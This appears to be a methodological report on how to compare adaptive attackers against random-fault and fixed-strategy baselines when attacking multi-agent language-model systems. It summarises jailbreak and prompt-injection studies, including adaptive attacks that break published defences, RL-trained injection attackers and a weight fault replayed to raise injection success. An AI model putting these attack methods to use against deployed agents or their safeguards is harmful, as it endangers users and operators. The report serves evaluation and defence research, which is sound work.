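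Random faults should enter through the same interface as the attacker's changes. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network underneath the agents in 3,600 runs, and in 36.0% of them the receiving agent showed none of the symptoms they tracked. Corrupted network packets never led an agent to accept corrupted content. If an attacker rewrites messages while the random baseline corrupts packets, the attacker will seem more skilled simply because its changes reach the agents.

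Clean runs should pass through the same software as the other runs, since intercepting messages may itself slow or reformat them. Zhou and colleagues sent their clean runs through the interceptor with an operation that changes nothing. Seyedghorban and colleagues built a tool that injects faults at the same points where it records events, and marks each fault in the record. A delayed message then appears in the same place in the trace as its undelayed counterpart, so the two runs are easy to compare.

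The last step is to check which scheduled faults were applied, by comparing each original message with the delivered one. Suppose the experimenter schedules ten faults across message positions 1 to 100, and a run ends after 60 messages. On average, four of the faults never happen, so the random arm is weaker than a ten-fault arm should be, and faults late in the run are under-represented. Discarding short runs introduces another bias, since a run may have ended early because the checker noticed an earlier fault. It is safer to report the result for all scheduled runs first, then for runs with applied faults, along with a count of the faults applied at each place.

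### Two baselines for two claims

One kind of random baseline reproduces faults at their natural rates. Its value depends on how plausible the fault model is compared with actual faults, which Arlat and Crouzet (2003) call fault representativeness. If one message in 1,000 is garbled in ordinary use, a payment run of 100 messages contains a garbled message about 9.5% of the time. Comparing this baseline with an attacker supports the claim that attacks add more harm than ordinary accidents do. It cannot separate the attacker's skill from the number of failures, because the attacker makes ten alterations while natural faults average 0.1 per run.

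The other kind of baseline makes ten alterations per run, chosen at random from the same set available to the attacker. If the attacker does more harm than this baseline, its choice of where and how to alter messages mattered, not just the number of alterations. This baseline belongs in the sum of steps for the payment system. The comparison still can't establish adaptation, because the attacker could have made good choices before the run began.

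Rubey and colleagues give an example of selection increasing attack success without any feedback during the run. They tested tool-using agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. Averaged over random weight faults, the injections succeeded about as often as in clean runs (32.5% against 32.7% for their main model). They then took one random fault that had caused an injection to succeed and replayed it across the whole benchmark. Attack success rose from 31.0% to 43.0% overall, and from 57.0% to 92.0% on one group of tasks, while the agent did its ordinary work as well as before. The random average was accurate, but it didn't show how much an attacker could gain by choosing that fault.

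### The communication-fault study

The largest of these experiments on multi-agent systems, published by Zhou and colleagues in October 2026, included over 29,000 executions. Zhou and colleagues tested three language models and three ways of arranging the agents on 100 tasks from five domains, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. In the sequential layout, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to a final decision-maker. The flat layout adds a direct route from the worker to the decision-maker. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor delegates to the worker and judges the evidence that comes back.

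The main experiment had one clean condition and six fault conditions. In one fault condition, the request to the worker was lost. In the other five, the evidence handed off by the worker was lost, late, incomplete, corrupted or replaced by an old message. Of 16,200 scheduled faults, 15,882 reached their target, and the other 318 did not because the runs ended too early. The task failed in 80.2% of the runs where a fault was applied. Flat workflows succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, compared with 3.3% for sequential workflows and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

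Some tasks fail even in clean runs, so faults did not cause every failure in the 80.2%. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report the failure rate among faulted runs whose matching clean run succeeded. It was 96.5% to 97.2% in the sequential and hierarchical layouts, far too high for ordinary variation to explain, and 36.8% to 61.6% in the flat layout. The success rule was also strict. One run with a correct final answer counted as a failure because required evidence was missing. None of these figures estimates how often random faults would cause something like an unauthorised payment.

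The gap between layouts depends heavily on where the faults fell. The flat layout's spare route begins after the worker has produced the evidence, so it helps only with faults at the handoff, which is where they occurred in five of the six conditions. The flat layout's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential layout's when the handoff was lost, but the difference was less than one point when an earlier message was lost.

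The website administration tasks show how this affects a "random" baseline. The first three rows below give success rates for the model DeepSeek V4 Flash when a single message was lost, counting only tasks with a successful clean run. The last two rows are averages of the first three under different distributions.

| Where the lost message falls | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the worker | 90.7% | 87.0% |
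| Result returned by a tool | 72.2% | 75.9% |
| Handoff of evidence | 0.0% | 94.4% |
| Each place equally likely | 54.3% | 85.8% |
| One-sixth requests, five-sixths handoffs | 15.1% | 93.2% |

The sequential system's success rate after losing a random message ranges from 0% to 90.7%, depending on the distribution. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether an attacker that causes failure in half of all runs looks strong or weak.

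The traces show why the location of a fault matters so much. In these tasks the worker calls tools repeatedly, so it can often recover a lost result by calling a tool again. Of 110 sequential and hierarchical runs that lost a tool result, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 received none, and all of them failed. No run called a tool after the handoff.

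The type of fault matters as much as its location. In the flat layout, corrupted evidence caused failure in 99.6% of shopping runs and 3.1% of software-repair runs, while incomplete evidence caused failure in 53.0% of shopping runs and 100.0% of software-repair runs. Severity also matters. In a smaller test of a recovery mechanism that fetches evidence again, all 18 sequential runs recovered when the fault affected only the first handoff, and none of 18 recovered when it also affected the replacement.

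Some faults also leave no immediate sign of trouble. Among 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the run continued normally and failed later. The share was 76.2% for incomplete messages and zero for lost or late handoffs. A random arm made up mostly of lost messages would therefore suggest that failures show immediate signs, which is poor preparation for an attacker that prefers to leave messages readable.

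### Whether the agent could have known better

A silent failure may suggest that the agent believed a false message it should have doubted. To support this conclusion, a test must show that contrary evidence was available to the agent before it acted. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checked this condition in 1,191 faulted executions, 1,189 of which delivered the fault. It tested single tool-using agents on retail and airline customer service, but the same problem arises whenever one agent passes a false statement to another.

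One of their four faults blocks a change to a flight reservation while the tool reports success. An agent can discover the problem by reading the reservation again. A test therefore needs to record when the false report arrives, when enough evidence to refute it arrives, and when the agent first uses the disputed fact. The test can show that the agent relied on a false fact despite visible counterevidence only if that evidence arrived before the first use.

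In the main analysis of this fault, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs (72%). In 57 of those 101 runs they never saw the refuting evidence, in 27 they saw it only after acting, and in 17 they saw it before acting. Across all 141 runs, agents saw the evidence in time in 57, and they relied on the false report in 17 of these, or about 30%. This rate is well below the overall 72%, but the difference does not measure how much seeing the evidence helps, because the two rates come from different mixtures of models. One model always reread the reservation before using the report, and another never did.

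For another fault, *SSCBench* moved a round trip's return date earlier so that it conflicted with the outbound flight in the same record. The contradiction was visible from the start, but agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs.

Small details of the interface changed these results. When the experimenters removed a cue to reread the reservation, rereading fell from 61 to 18 of 115 runs, and reliance on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. If an injector accidentally removes such a cue in the attack arm but not in the random arm, the attacker will appear more persuasive than it is. Experimenters could detect this mistake by recording when contrary evidence reached the agent in both arms.

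## When do more faults or more attempts explain the result?

An attacker that gets many tries will sometimes succeed by luck, just as ten random alterations sometimes produce an unauthorised payment. Before crediting the attacker with skill or learning, an experimenter needs to know how much harm the same number of random tries would have caused.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the attacker learns nothing between them. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and

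P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01). The chance of at least one success rises to about 60% with 90 attempts and 98% with 400, although the last attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. In the payment system, harm occurs in 1% of clean runs and 25% of attacked runs. Ten independent alterations would produce that increase if each had a 2.7% chance of causing harm.

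Repeated attempts can explain much of what looks like learning. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), an attacking model had up to 15 attempts against an agent that started afresh each time, and the attacker could see the agent's earlier responses. It succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 7.9–16.8% of the time within 15 rounds. By the formula, 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time, so repetition alone could account for most of the rise. The first-round rate is too close to zero to estimate how much repetition contributed. Only a comparison that withholds the attacker's history could show that.

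Attempts can also differ from one another without any adaptation. One method in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* works through a list of attacks ranked by past success on other requests, without using the target's responses. Against GPT-5.2, it succeeded on 36% of requests with one attempt, 69% with three and 77% with five.

### When p differs between tasks

Some real tasks are easier to attack than others. Every case in the table below has an average chance of success of 1% per attempt, but the cases differ in how that chance is spread across tasks.

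| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 90 attempts | 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every task | 1% | 9.6% | 59.5% | 98.2% |
| 2% on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| 10% on a tenth of the tasks, 0 on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

When the chance of success varies across tasks, the success rate over several attempts is always lower than if every task had the average chance, because extra attempts have no effect on tasks that are already broken or can't be broken. Putting the average p into the formula therefore overstates the effect of repetition, and may lead an experimenter to wrongly conclude that repetition explains a result that required skill.

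*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how differences between tasks in p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, shape success rates over thousands of attempts. If every task had p = 0.5, the share of tasks still unbroken would halve with each attempt, falling below 1% after seven attempts and below 0.1% after ten. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unbroken share after K attempts would be 1/(K + 1), so it would take 99 attempts to reach 1% and 999 to reach 0.1%. The decline is slow because a few tasks have a tiny p. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in data on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that all K attempts failed followed (1 − p)^K, but the average of that chance over all requests fell far more slowly, roughly as a power of K. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the average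 follows a clean power law, but also attributes the curve's shape to variation between requests.

If attempts are independent and each task has a fixed success probability p, the attacker tends to break the easier tasks first, so the chance that the next attempt breaks a still-unbroken task can only stay level or fall. If that chance rises, independent repetition at a fixed p cannot be the whole explanation. The attacker may be learning, or a fixed list of attacks may happen to have its best ones near the end. A falling chance doesn't rule out learning, because the learning may be too weak to offset the greater difficulty of the remaining tasks.

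### Repeating the request unchanged

The most direct way to control for extra attempts is to send the unmodified request as many times as the attacker sends modified ones. The evidence on this baseline comes from jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a single model comply with a request it is meant to refuse.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the 89% rate got 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings that control how the model picks its words. The other method used 500 optimisation steps to prepare its text and then got a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time, so the two rates can't be compared.

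Chouldechova and colleagues then collected 49 responses per request under each setting. The single-response success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly higher, which is enough for repeated sampling to produce successes.

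In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to the model Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a highly random setting. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The earlier study that supplied the requests had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 tries each. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most responses. The 83% figure also overstates how dangerous the model was, because some of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, including one about how subscriptions to adult websites work.

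Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 harmful requests and an ordinary level of randomness. With one response per request from Llama 2, no unmodified request succeeded under any of their three evaluators. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% according to a check for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated about 42%. Repetition uncovered some real failures, but the 100% figure mostly shows that a model will eventually produce something, possibly incoherent, that contains no refusal phrase.

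The chance of at least one evaluator error grows with the number of attempts by the same formula as the chance of at least one successful attack. An evaluator that wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks has a 63% chance of making at least one such error in 100 harmless responses. An arm with more attempts therefore gets more false successes as well as more real ones, and correcting for this requires an estimate of the evaluator's error rates. The payment system largely avoids the problem because comparing payments with a list of approved invoices requires little judgement.

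Nguyen and colleagues also showed how much a ranking can depend on the number of tries. They compared a fixed fictional template with a method that repeatedly rewrites a request in response to earlier results. Rewriting led by 64% to 32% when it had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and the template had one response. When they instead gave the template five responses and rewriting a single search of up to five rounds, the template led by 66% to 16%. The reversal can't be attributed to the number of attempts alone, because rewriting lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its attempts.

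The template's own improvement is easier to interpret because only its number of responses changed. If every request had the same 32% chance of success per response, five responses would have raised the success rate to 85%. The actual rate was 66%, as we would expect if some requests were much harder than others.

### What can be held equal

"Equal budgets" can refer to several resources, and equalising one usually leaves the others unequal. The tokens in the table are the word fragments that language models read and write.

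| Held equal | In the payment system | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Ten tries at altering a message | How many alterations take effect |
| Applied faults | Ten messages delivered in altered form | How damaging each alteration is |
| Corrupted agents | One worker under the attacker's control | How many of its messages the attacker changes |
| Severity | Each alteration replaces one account number | Which messages change, and when |
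| Tokens | The same amount of text read and written by the attacker | How many tries the text is divided into |
| Computation | The same processing, including preparation | How often the attacker sees a response |

Which resource to equalise depends on what limits the attacker in practice. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 jailbreak methods at equal numbers of calls to the target model. Every method needs these calls, commercial services restrict them, and outsiders can count them but cannot measure the computation inside a commercial model. Failed attempts and warm-up calls count towards the budget. Calls to the attacker's own model are recorded separately. With at most 20 calls to GPT-5, one method averaged 45 calls to its own model per request, while random perturbation needed none. The comparison does not count token use or the human labour of writing templates.

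*AutoPI* adds a "limit test" to its equal-compute comparison, giving each attacker as many attempts as time and computing resources allow. This test shows how far each attacker can get, but an attacker could come out ahead merely because it had more tries. *AgentSecBench* instead permits exactly one altered observation per attacked task, so a difference between two defences can't be due to one having faced more faults.

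Using several attackers also increases the number of attempts. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together discovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. But the three models also had three times as many attempts, so a fair comparison would give the best model that many attempts too.

Attackers may not use their full budget. Many stop at the first success. A report should therefore give both the permitted budget and the average amount used.

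### Why harm per applied fault can mislead

Dividing harm by the number of applied faults (those that take hold) is a flawed way to remove the effect of volume, because that number depends partly on the attacker's choices. An attacker can therefore score higher by making worse choices.

Suppose a careful attacker applies all ten alterations in every run and causes harm in 25% of runs, or 2.5 percentage points per alteration. A clumsy attacker has the same budget, but its alterations are so conspicuous that the checker often halts the run early. On average only five take effect, and harm occurs in 15% of runs, or 3 percentage points per alteration. The clumsy attacker appears more efficient because the checker's early halts reduce the number of alterations counted.

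Comparing only runs in which all ten alterations took effect would bring back the bias from discarding short runs, because for the clumsy attacker those are the runs in which the checker detected nothing.

Harm per alteration also changes with the size of the budget, even when every alteration is equally dangerous. If each alteration independently has a 2.7% chance of causing harm, the ratio is 2.7 percentage points with one alteration, about 2.4 with ten and about 1.5 with fifty.

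Some studies invert the ratio and report the budget used per success. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget used by the success rate. An attacker that succeeds 1% of the time with one attempt and another that succeeds 10% of the time with ten both use 100 attempts per success, but the second does ten times as much harm per target. The result also depends on which goals are counted. In *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), a new method reduced the number of attempts by 19.9–50.5% on goals that all the compared methods achieved, and by 39.1–59.5% on all goals.

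### Harm against budget

A better approach is to measure each arm at several budgets and plot harm against budget. The vertical gap between two curves is the difference in harm at the same budget. The horizontal gap is the extra budget the weaker arm would need to cause the same harm as the stronger one.

Let H_R(r) be expected harm with r random faults, and H_A(b) expected harm with b faults chosen by the attacker. The random equivalent of the attack is the r for which

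H_R(r) = H_A(b)

and r/b is the number of random faults that equal one chosen fault. In the payment system, ten random alterations cause harm in 4% of runs, including the 1% that fail anyway. If alterations act independently, the other arms compare as follows:

| Arm | Harm with ten alterations | Random alterations needed for equal harm | Random faults per chosen fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy | 15% | About 50 | About 5 |
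| Adaptive attacker | 25% | About 90 | About 9 |

On the same assumption, the fixed strategy would need about 18 alterations to cause as much harm as the adaptive attacker does with ten. The adaptive attacker's advantage then equals about eight extra alterations, which may be easier to interpret than a 10-point difference in harm.

The independence assumption probably doesn't hold for so many faults. A run has only about 100 messages, and altering 90 of them would probably cause so much disagreement that the checker released no payments. The random curve might level off at 8% and then fall. In that case, no number of random faults would match the effect of ten chosen ones, and the number of faults could not explain the attacker's result. An experimenter has to measure the curve to find out.

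Faults within one run can also reinforce each other. If each of the three workers independently proposes the same wrong payment 10% of the time, at least two of them agree on it 2.8% of the time, as calculated earlier. If faults raise the rate to 20%, at least two agree 10.4% of the time, so doubling the rate of wrong proposals causes almost four times as much harm. Harm that rises faster than the number of faults may therefore come from the voting rule and not from an attacker that improves as it goes. Because faults can interact in this way, each fault budget also needs its own runs. An experimenter can't get the result for five alterations from the first five in a run of ten.

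Curves from jailbreak research show why one budget is not enough. *Fair ASR* includes a method that revises its prompts in light of the target's responses and a baseline that perturbs the request at random. Their success rates are comparable within each row of this table, but not between the first two rows and the others, which use different requests and a different judge:

| Target model | Calls allowed | Revision with feedback | Random perturbation |
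|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 31% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 43% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 50% | 7% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the method with feedback does better at five calls and worse at 100, so a study that reported only one of these budgets would miss the reversal. On GPT-5, random perturbation is far behind at 20 calls. Feedback may not explain most of that gap, because the two methods also differ in whether a language model rewrites the request. He and colleagues tested a variant that rewrites the request once and then perturbs it at random. It reached 49% on GPT-5, so most of the gap may come from rewriting, which needs no feedback.

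Extra attempts can also make little difference. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tested two kinds of random variation against the same defended model, with up to a hundred queries each. Going from one query to a hundred raised the success rate from 4.7% to 67.0% for one kind, but by only 3 percentage points for the other. The number of queries can't explain that gap.

### Mechanical and behavioural harm

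Harm can grow with the number of corrupted agents even if the remaining agents behave as before. Suppose a group needs three votes out of five to act, and all five agents want to act. Reversing two votes leaves three in favour, and reversing a third blocks the action. The outcome changes abruptly because of the voting threshold, without any agent being misled.

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) separates this mechanical effect from changes in the agents' own choices. The agents played Stag Hunt, a game in which each player chooses between a joint hunt (Stag) and a safe individual reward (Hare). In the main setting, the hunt succeeded if at least three of five agents chose Stag. The agents moved in turn and could see earlier moves. The simulator recorded each corrupted agent's original choice and then reversed it. Later agents saw the reversed choice, which also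 counted towards the outcome.

The hunt succeeded in 97.2% of rounds with one of the five agents corrupted, but in only 12.3% with four corrupted. When Liu and colleagues applied the same three-vote rule to the agents' original choices, success fell only from 97.2% to 77.8%. About 19 points of the 85-point drop in executed success also appear in the original choices, and the other 65 or so points come from the reversal itself. The executed outcomes alone could therefore overstate how much the corrupted messages reduced the agents' willingness to cooperate.

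The split is not a clean causal estimate. The five-agent groups had no matching condition without corruption, so we don't know how often they would have chosen Stag without it. Success calculated from the agents' original choices can't replace that control, because agents made those choices after seeing reversed moves. The experiment also changed the messages agents saw and the choices that counted at the same time. Measuring the effect of misleading messages alone would require a condition that alters the messages but executes the original choices.

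In a smaller comparison in the same study, two attacks corrupted the same number of agents but caused different numbers of faults. One reversed each corrupted agent's choice, and the other replaced it with a random one. Success in the first round was 61.1% under reversal and 82.2% under random replacement, but the difference had disappeared by the third round. A random choice between two options matches the original half the time, so random replacement changed only about half as many moves as reversal. The early difference could therefore be due to the number of faults rather than to reversal being a better strategy.

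For the payment system, this suggests recording both what each worker proposed before any alteration and what the checker received. If the workers' own proposals remain correct while harm rises, the attacker is causing the harm by replacing messages, not by persuading the agents.

### Many successes from one weakness

A long list of successful attacks may contain very few different ones. In *PIPETTE*, He and colleagues compared two methods, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that train an attacking model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions. Both attacked the model Qwen3-4B on 560 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

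He and colleagues then used each collection to train the target to resist injections, and tested the hardened models against three attacks not used in training. Under reinforcement learning, PISmith's larger collection gave worse protection than RL-Hammer's. The strongest unseen attack succeeded on 47.5% of tasks after training on PISmith's collection, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. This suggests that having more successful attacks does not necessarily mean having found more weaknesses.

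PISmith's collection also gave worse protection in two of three other combinations of model and training method, but all three differences were only one or two tasks out of 40. The evidence that more successes can produce a weaker defence therefore comes mainly from one large gap.

He and colleagues used a language model to describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, and grouped the descriptions into recurring strategies. At regular intervals during the attackers' training, they scored how well the strategies found so far explained a set of unseen attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or declined after the first two intervals. Both attackers kept producing successful injections, apparently by rewording strategies they already had. When He and colleagues rewarded an attacker for successes that known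 strategies could not explain, the score reached about 0.60.

An attacker may learn one effective alteration from the checker's first few refusals and then use it on 50 more invoices. The 50 extra payments are real harm but weak evidence of continued adaptation, because a frozen copy of the attack, made after the discovery, could have caused them too.

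## What does a fixed-strategy baseline rule out that random faults do not?

An attacker that does more harm than the same number of random faults must have chosen its faults well, but it may have made every choice before the run began. A fixed-strategy baseline measures how much harm good planning can do without feedback.

### Hitting the critical node

In *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control*, Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022) describe a network of n nodes in which one node connects two groups. A fault that strikes a single node at random disables the connecting node with probability 1/n, whereas an attacker that wants to split the network targets it. The survey attributes this difference mainly to what the attacker learns about the system before the attack.

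Suppose a network has 100 nodes, one of them critical, and the attacker may remove seven. Seven random removals include the critical node 7% of the time. An attacker with a map of the network removes it every time, and watching the network during the attack would not improve that result.

Now suppose the attacker has no map, but the nodes are numbered and each removal reveals whether the critical node has a higher or lower number. An adaptive attacker can halve the range each time, and so always finds the node within seven removals. A list of seven nodes written in advance does no better than a random list.

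| | Random faults | Fixed strategy | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker has a map | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Attacker has no map | 7% | 7% | 100% |

The adaptive attacker beats random faults by 93 points in both rows. The whole gap comes from targeting when the attacker has a map, and from feedback when it doesn't. Without the fixed-strategy results in the middle column, the two cases would look the same.

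Ruj and Pal (2022), in *Cascading Failures in Smart Grids under Random, Targeted and Adaptive Attacks*, simulated all three kinds of attack on electricity grids. Each grid consisted of a power network and a communication network that depended on each other, so damage to one spread to the other and back. They measured the size of the largest group of nodes that remained connected. In the targeted attacks, more important nodes, such as those with more shortest paths running through them, were more likely to be removed. The adaptive attacks removed the same number of nodes in several rounds and recalculated importance before each round.

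Targeted removal of about 2.2% of either large network could break it up, while both stayed connected after random removal. Targeting was most effective where a few hubs held many of the connections. Where connections were spread more evenly, the surviving group could be twice as large.

In Ruj and Pal's model, removing nodes in rounds did more damage than removing the same number at once, so the number of faults can't explain the adaptive advantage. Feedback may not explain it either, because the attacker is assumed to know the whole grid, and the damage follows from the grid's structure by fixed rules. Such an attacker could simulate every round beforehand and choose a fixed list of nodes whose removal would do equal damage. The non-adaptive attack instead ranked nodes by their importance in the undamaged grid, which is a weaker plan than the attacker's knowledge allows. The comparison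 therefore measures the value of recalculating importance as nodes are removed, which the attacker can do without observing the grid.

### Two experiments with self-driving software

*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) tested malware that alters a car's camera images so that the car misjudges where a nearby vehicle or pedestrian is heading. The tests ran in simulation against Baidu's driving software, Apollo. The malware chose which object to attack, when to start and how long to continue, while random attacks left all three to chance. The malware caused crashes in 299 of 568 runs (52.6%), compared with none in 131 runs with random attacks. Forced emergency braking occurred in 75.2% of runs with the malware and 2.3% of runs with random attacks.

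Jha and colleagues conclude that timing is critical, but these two arms can't show how much timing contributed, because they also differ in target and duration. To isolate timing, an experimenter needs an arm in which attacks hit the same targets for the same length of time but start at random times.

The size of the gap is uncertain too. The malware's success rate was 84.1% in runs involving pedestrians and 31.7% in runs involving vehicles, so a fair comparison needs the same mix of driving scenarios in both arms. With only 131 random runs, there could have been no crashes even if the true crash rate were as high as about 2%.

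Some of the 52.6-point gap may also come from the duration of the attacks. The malware needed to alter 14 consecutive camera frames to cause an accident with a pedestrian and 48 to cause one with a vehicle. An attack of random length may stop too early to work, even if it is well timed.

The experiment also provides little evidence about learning. Jha and colleagues trained the malware's decision model beforehand to predict, from the car's distance, speed and acceleration, when an attack would be most dangerous, and during a run the malware waits for such a moment. It is weakly adaptive because its timing depends on what it observes, but it does not change its method after a failed attack or carry anything over to the next run. In the payment system, the equivalent would be an attacker that prepares one alteration and waits for a large invoice. A study that reports an effect of "adaptation"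 should state whether the attacker reacted to the situation or to the results of its own earlier attempts.

In an earlier study from the same group, *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) looked for the faults most likely to make self-driving software unsafe. They listed 98,400 possible faults, which would have taken 615 days to test in simulation. Using a statistical model of how errors spread through the software, they picked 561 in less than four hours, and 460 of those proved hazardous. By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards. Everything about the selected faults was settled before the test, with no observation during it, yet they beat random faults by an even wider margin than the malware did, so a wide margin over random faults is not evidence of adaptation.

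The random arm in this study was not a fair comparison either. If at least 460 of the 98,400 listed faults are hazardous, 5,000 random draws from the list should have hit about 23. The random injections hit none, which suggests they were drawn from a different set of faults. Some injections flipped single bits in the processor, and only 1.93% of those led to a wrong driving command. The gap between the arms probably reflects the kind of fault as well as how well the search chose faults.

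The 2019 search could also use planned timing because a simulated drive can be repeated. The 460 hazardous faults belonged to 68 of 7,200 scenes, and each scene could be specified in advance. Runs of language-model agents vary much more, so a plan to alter message 40 may change an instruction in one run and an acknowledgement in the next. A fixed strategy for a multi-agent system should instead identify its targets by sender and content, such as the planner's instruction for the third invoice. The strategy is still fixed as long as it doesn't depend on how the system responds to the attack.

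### The best plan that ignores feedback

The adaptivity gap, the worst-case ratio from optimisation theory described earlier, compares feedback with the best possible plan. For a problem I and a given budget, let A\*(I) be the highest expected harm that any attacker using feedback can cause, and F\*(I) the highest that any fixed strategy can cause. Then

adaptivity gap = the largest value of A\*(I) / F\*(I) over all problems I of a given kind

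In the network example, the ratio for a single problem is 1 if the attacker has a map and 100/7, or about 14, if it doesn't. For some kinds of problem, theorists can prove that the gap is small. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák showed that when items of uncertain size go into a knapsack, a fixed packing order can always achieve at least a quarter of the best adaptive value. Nobody has a comparable bound for attacks on language-model agents, so experimenters have to estimate the benefit of feedback using attackers they can build.

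The definition is still useful for interpreting such an experiment. If A is the harm from the adaptive attacker tested and F the harm from the fixed strategy tested, then

A − F = (A − F\*) + (F\* − F)

F\* − F is how far the tested fixed strategy falls short of the best one, so it can't be negative. The measured difference, A − F, is therefore an upper limit on the adaptive attacker's advantage over the best fixed strategy. Finding a better fixed strategy lowers this limit. In the payment system, the limit is 10 points when the fixed strategy causes harm in 15% of runs, but the true advantage could be lower, or even negative.

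### Choosing the fixed strategy

A weak fixed strategy exaggerates the effect of adaptation, so an experimenter should try several and keep the best. Even a fixed strategy can include wording tailored to each invoice and ten different alterations instead of one repeated, all written with the same language model the adaptive attacker uses.

The experimenter should choose the best strategy on one set of tasks and measure it on another. Suppose 20 candidate strategies would each cause harm in 15% of runs over the long term, and the experimenter tries each on 40 tasks. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will score about 26% on average. Against that figure, the adaptive attacker's 25% would look like no advantage, even though the chosen strategy would cause harm in only about 15% of runs on new tasks. The same precaution applies to the adaptive attacker if its designers picked it from several versions.

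Both attackers should also receive the same tuning effort, measured in versions tried, practice runs against the system, computation and hours of work. An adaptive attacker refined over 1,000 practice runs will probably beat a template copied from an old paper, even if feedback during the test doesn't help it. Practice runs also provide feedback, but they do so before the test, when both attackers can use it.

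A jailbreak study shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, compared three ways of choosing among 17 moves for revising a request to the model Qwen3-8B, with at most five turns per request:

| How the attacker chose its moves | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
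| At random | 64% |
| The same move every time | 74% |
| With a learned policy | 96% |

The learned policy beats random choice by 32 points and repeating one fixed move by 22, and a better fixed sequence might narrow the gap further. Repeating one move is a very limited fixed strategy, since 17 moves over five turns allow about 1.4 million sequences.

Feedback during the test probably explains little of the remaining 22 points. The policy chooses each move from the current prompt, the turn number, the previous move and a flag for whether the attack has ended, but not from the target's replies. Its advantage probably comes mostly from training, which took about 15 hours and used 200 requests kept separate from the test. In this report's terms, the learned policy is much closer to a well-prepared fixed strategy than to an adaptive attacker.

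### Defences that hold against fixed attacks and fail against adaptive ones

Several prominent studies report that defences stop fixed attacks but fail against adaptive ones. The best known, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced those defences had reported success rates near zero for the attacks they tested. The adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

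Two of the defences try to keep an agent focused on the user's request. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. In a competition, over 500 participants also found a total of 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

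Nasr and colleagues define an adaptive attacker as one that changes its strategy to counter a defence's design and uses considerable resources to do so. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and deliberately set no tight limit on computation, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. This is a sound way to refute a claim of robustness, since one working attack method is enough. But the new attacks differed from the fixed ones in knowledge of the defence, feedback and number of tries, so the rise from 1% to 95% is not an estimate of the adaptation effect.

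One of their observations suggests that the attacker may not have needed feedback from the defended system. For the defences that work by changing the prompt, the same types of attack succeeded with and without the defence. An attacker could therefore have developed attacks on an undefended copy of the model and used them as a fixed strategy. Nobody tested this, so we don't know how well it would have worked.

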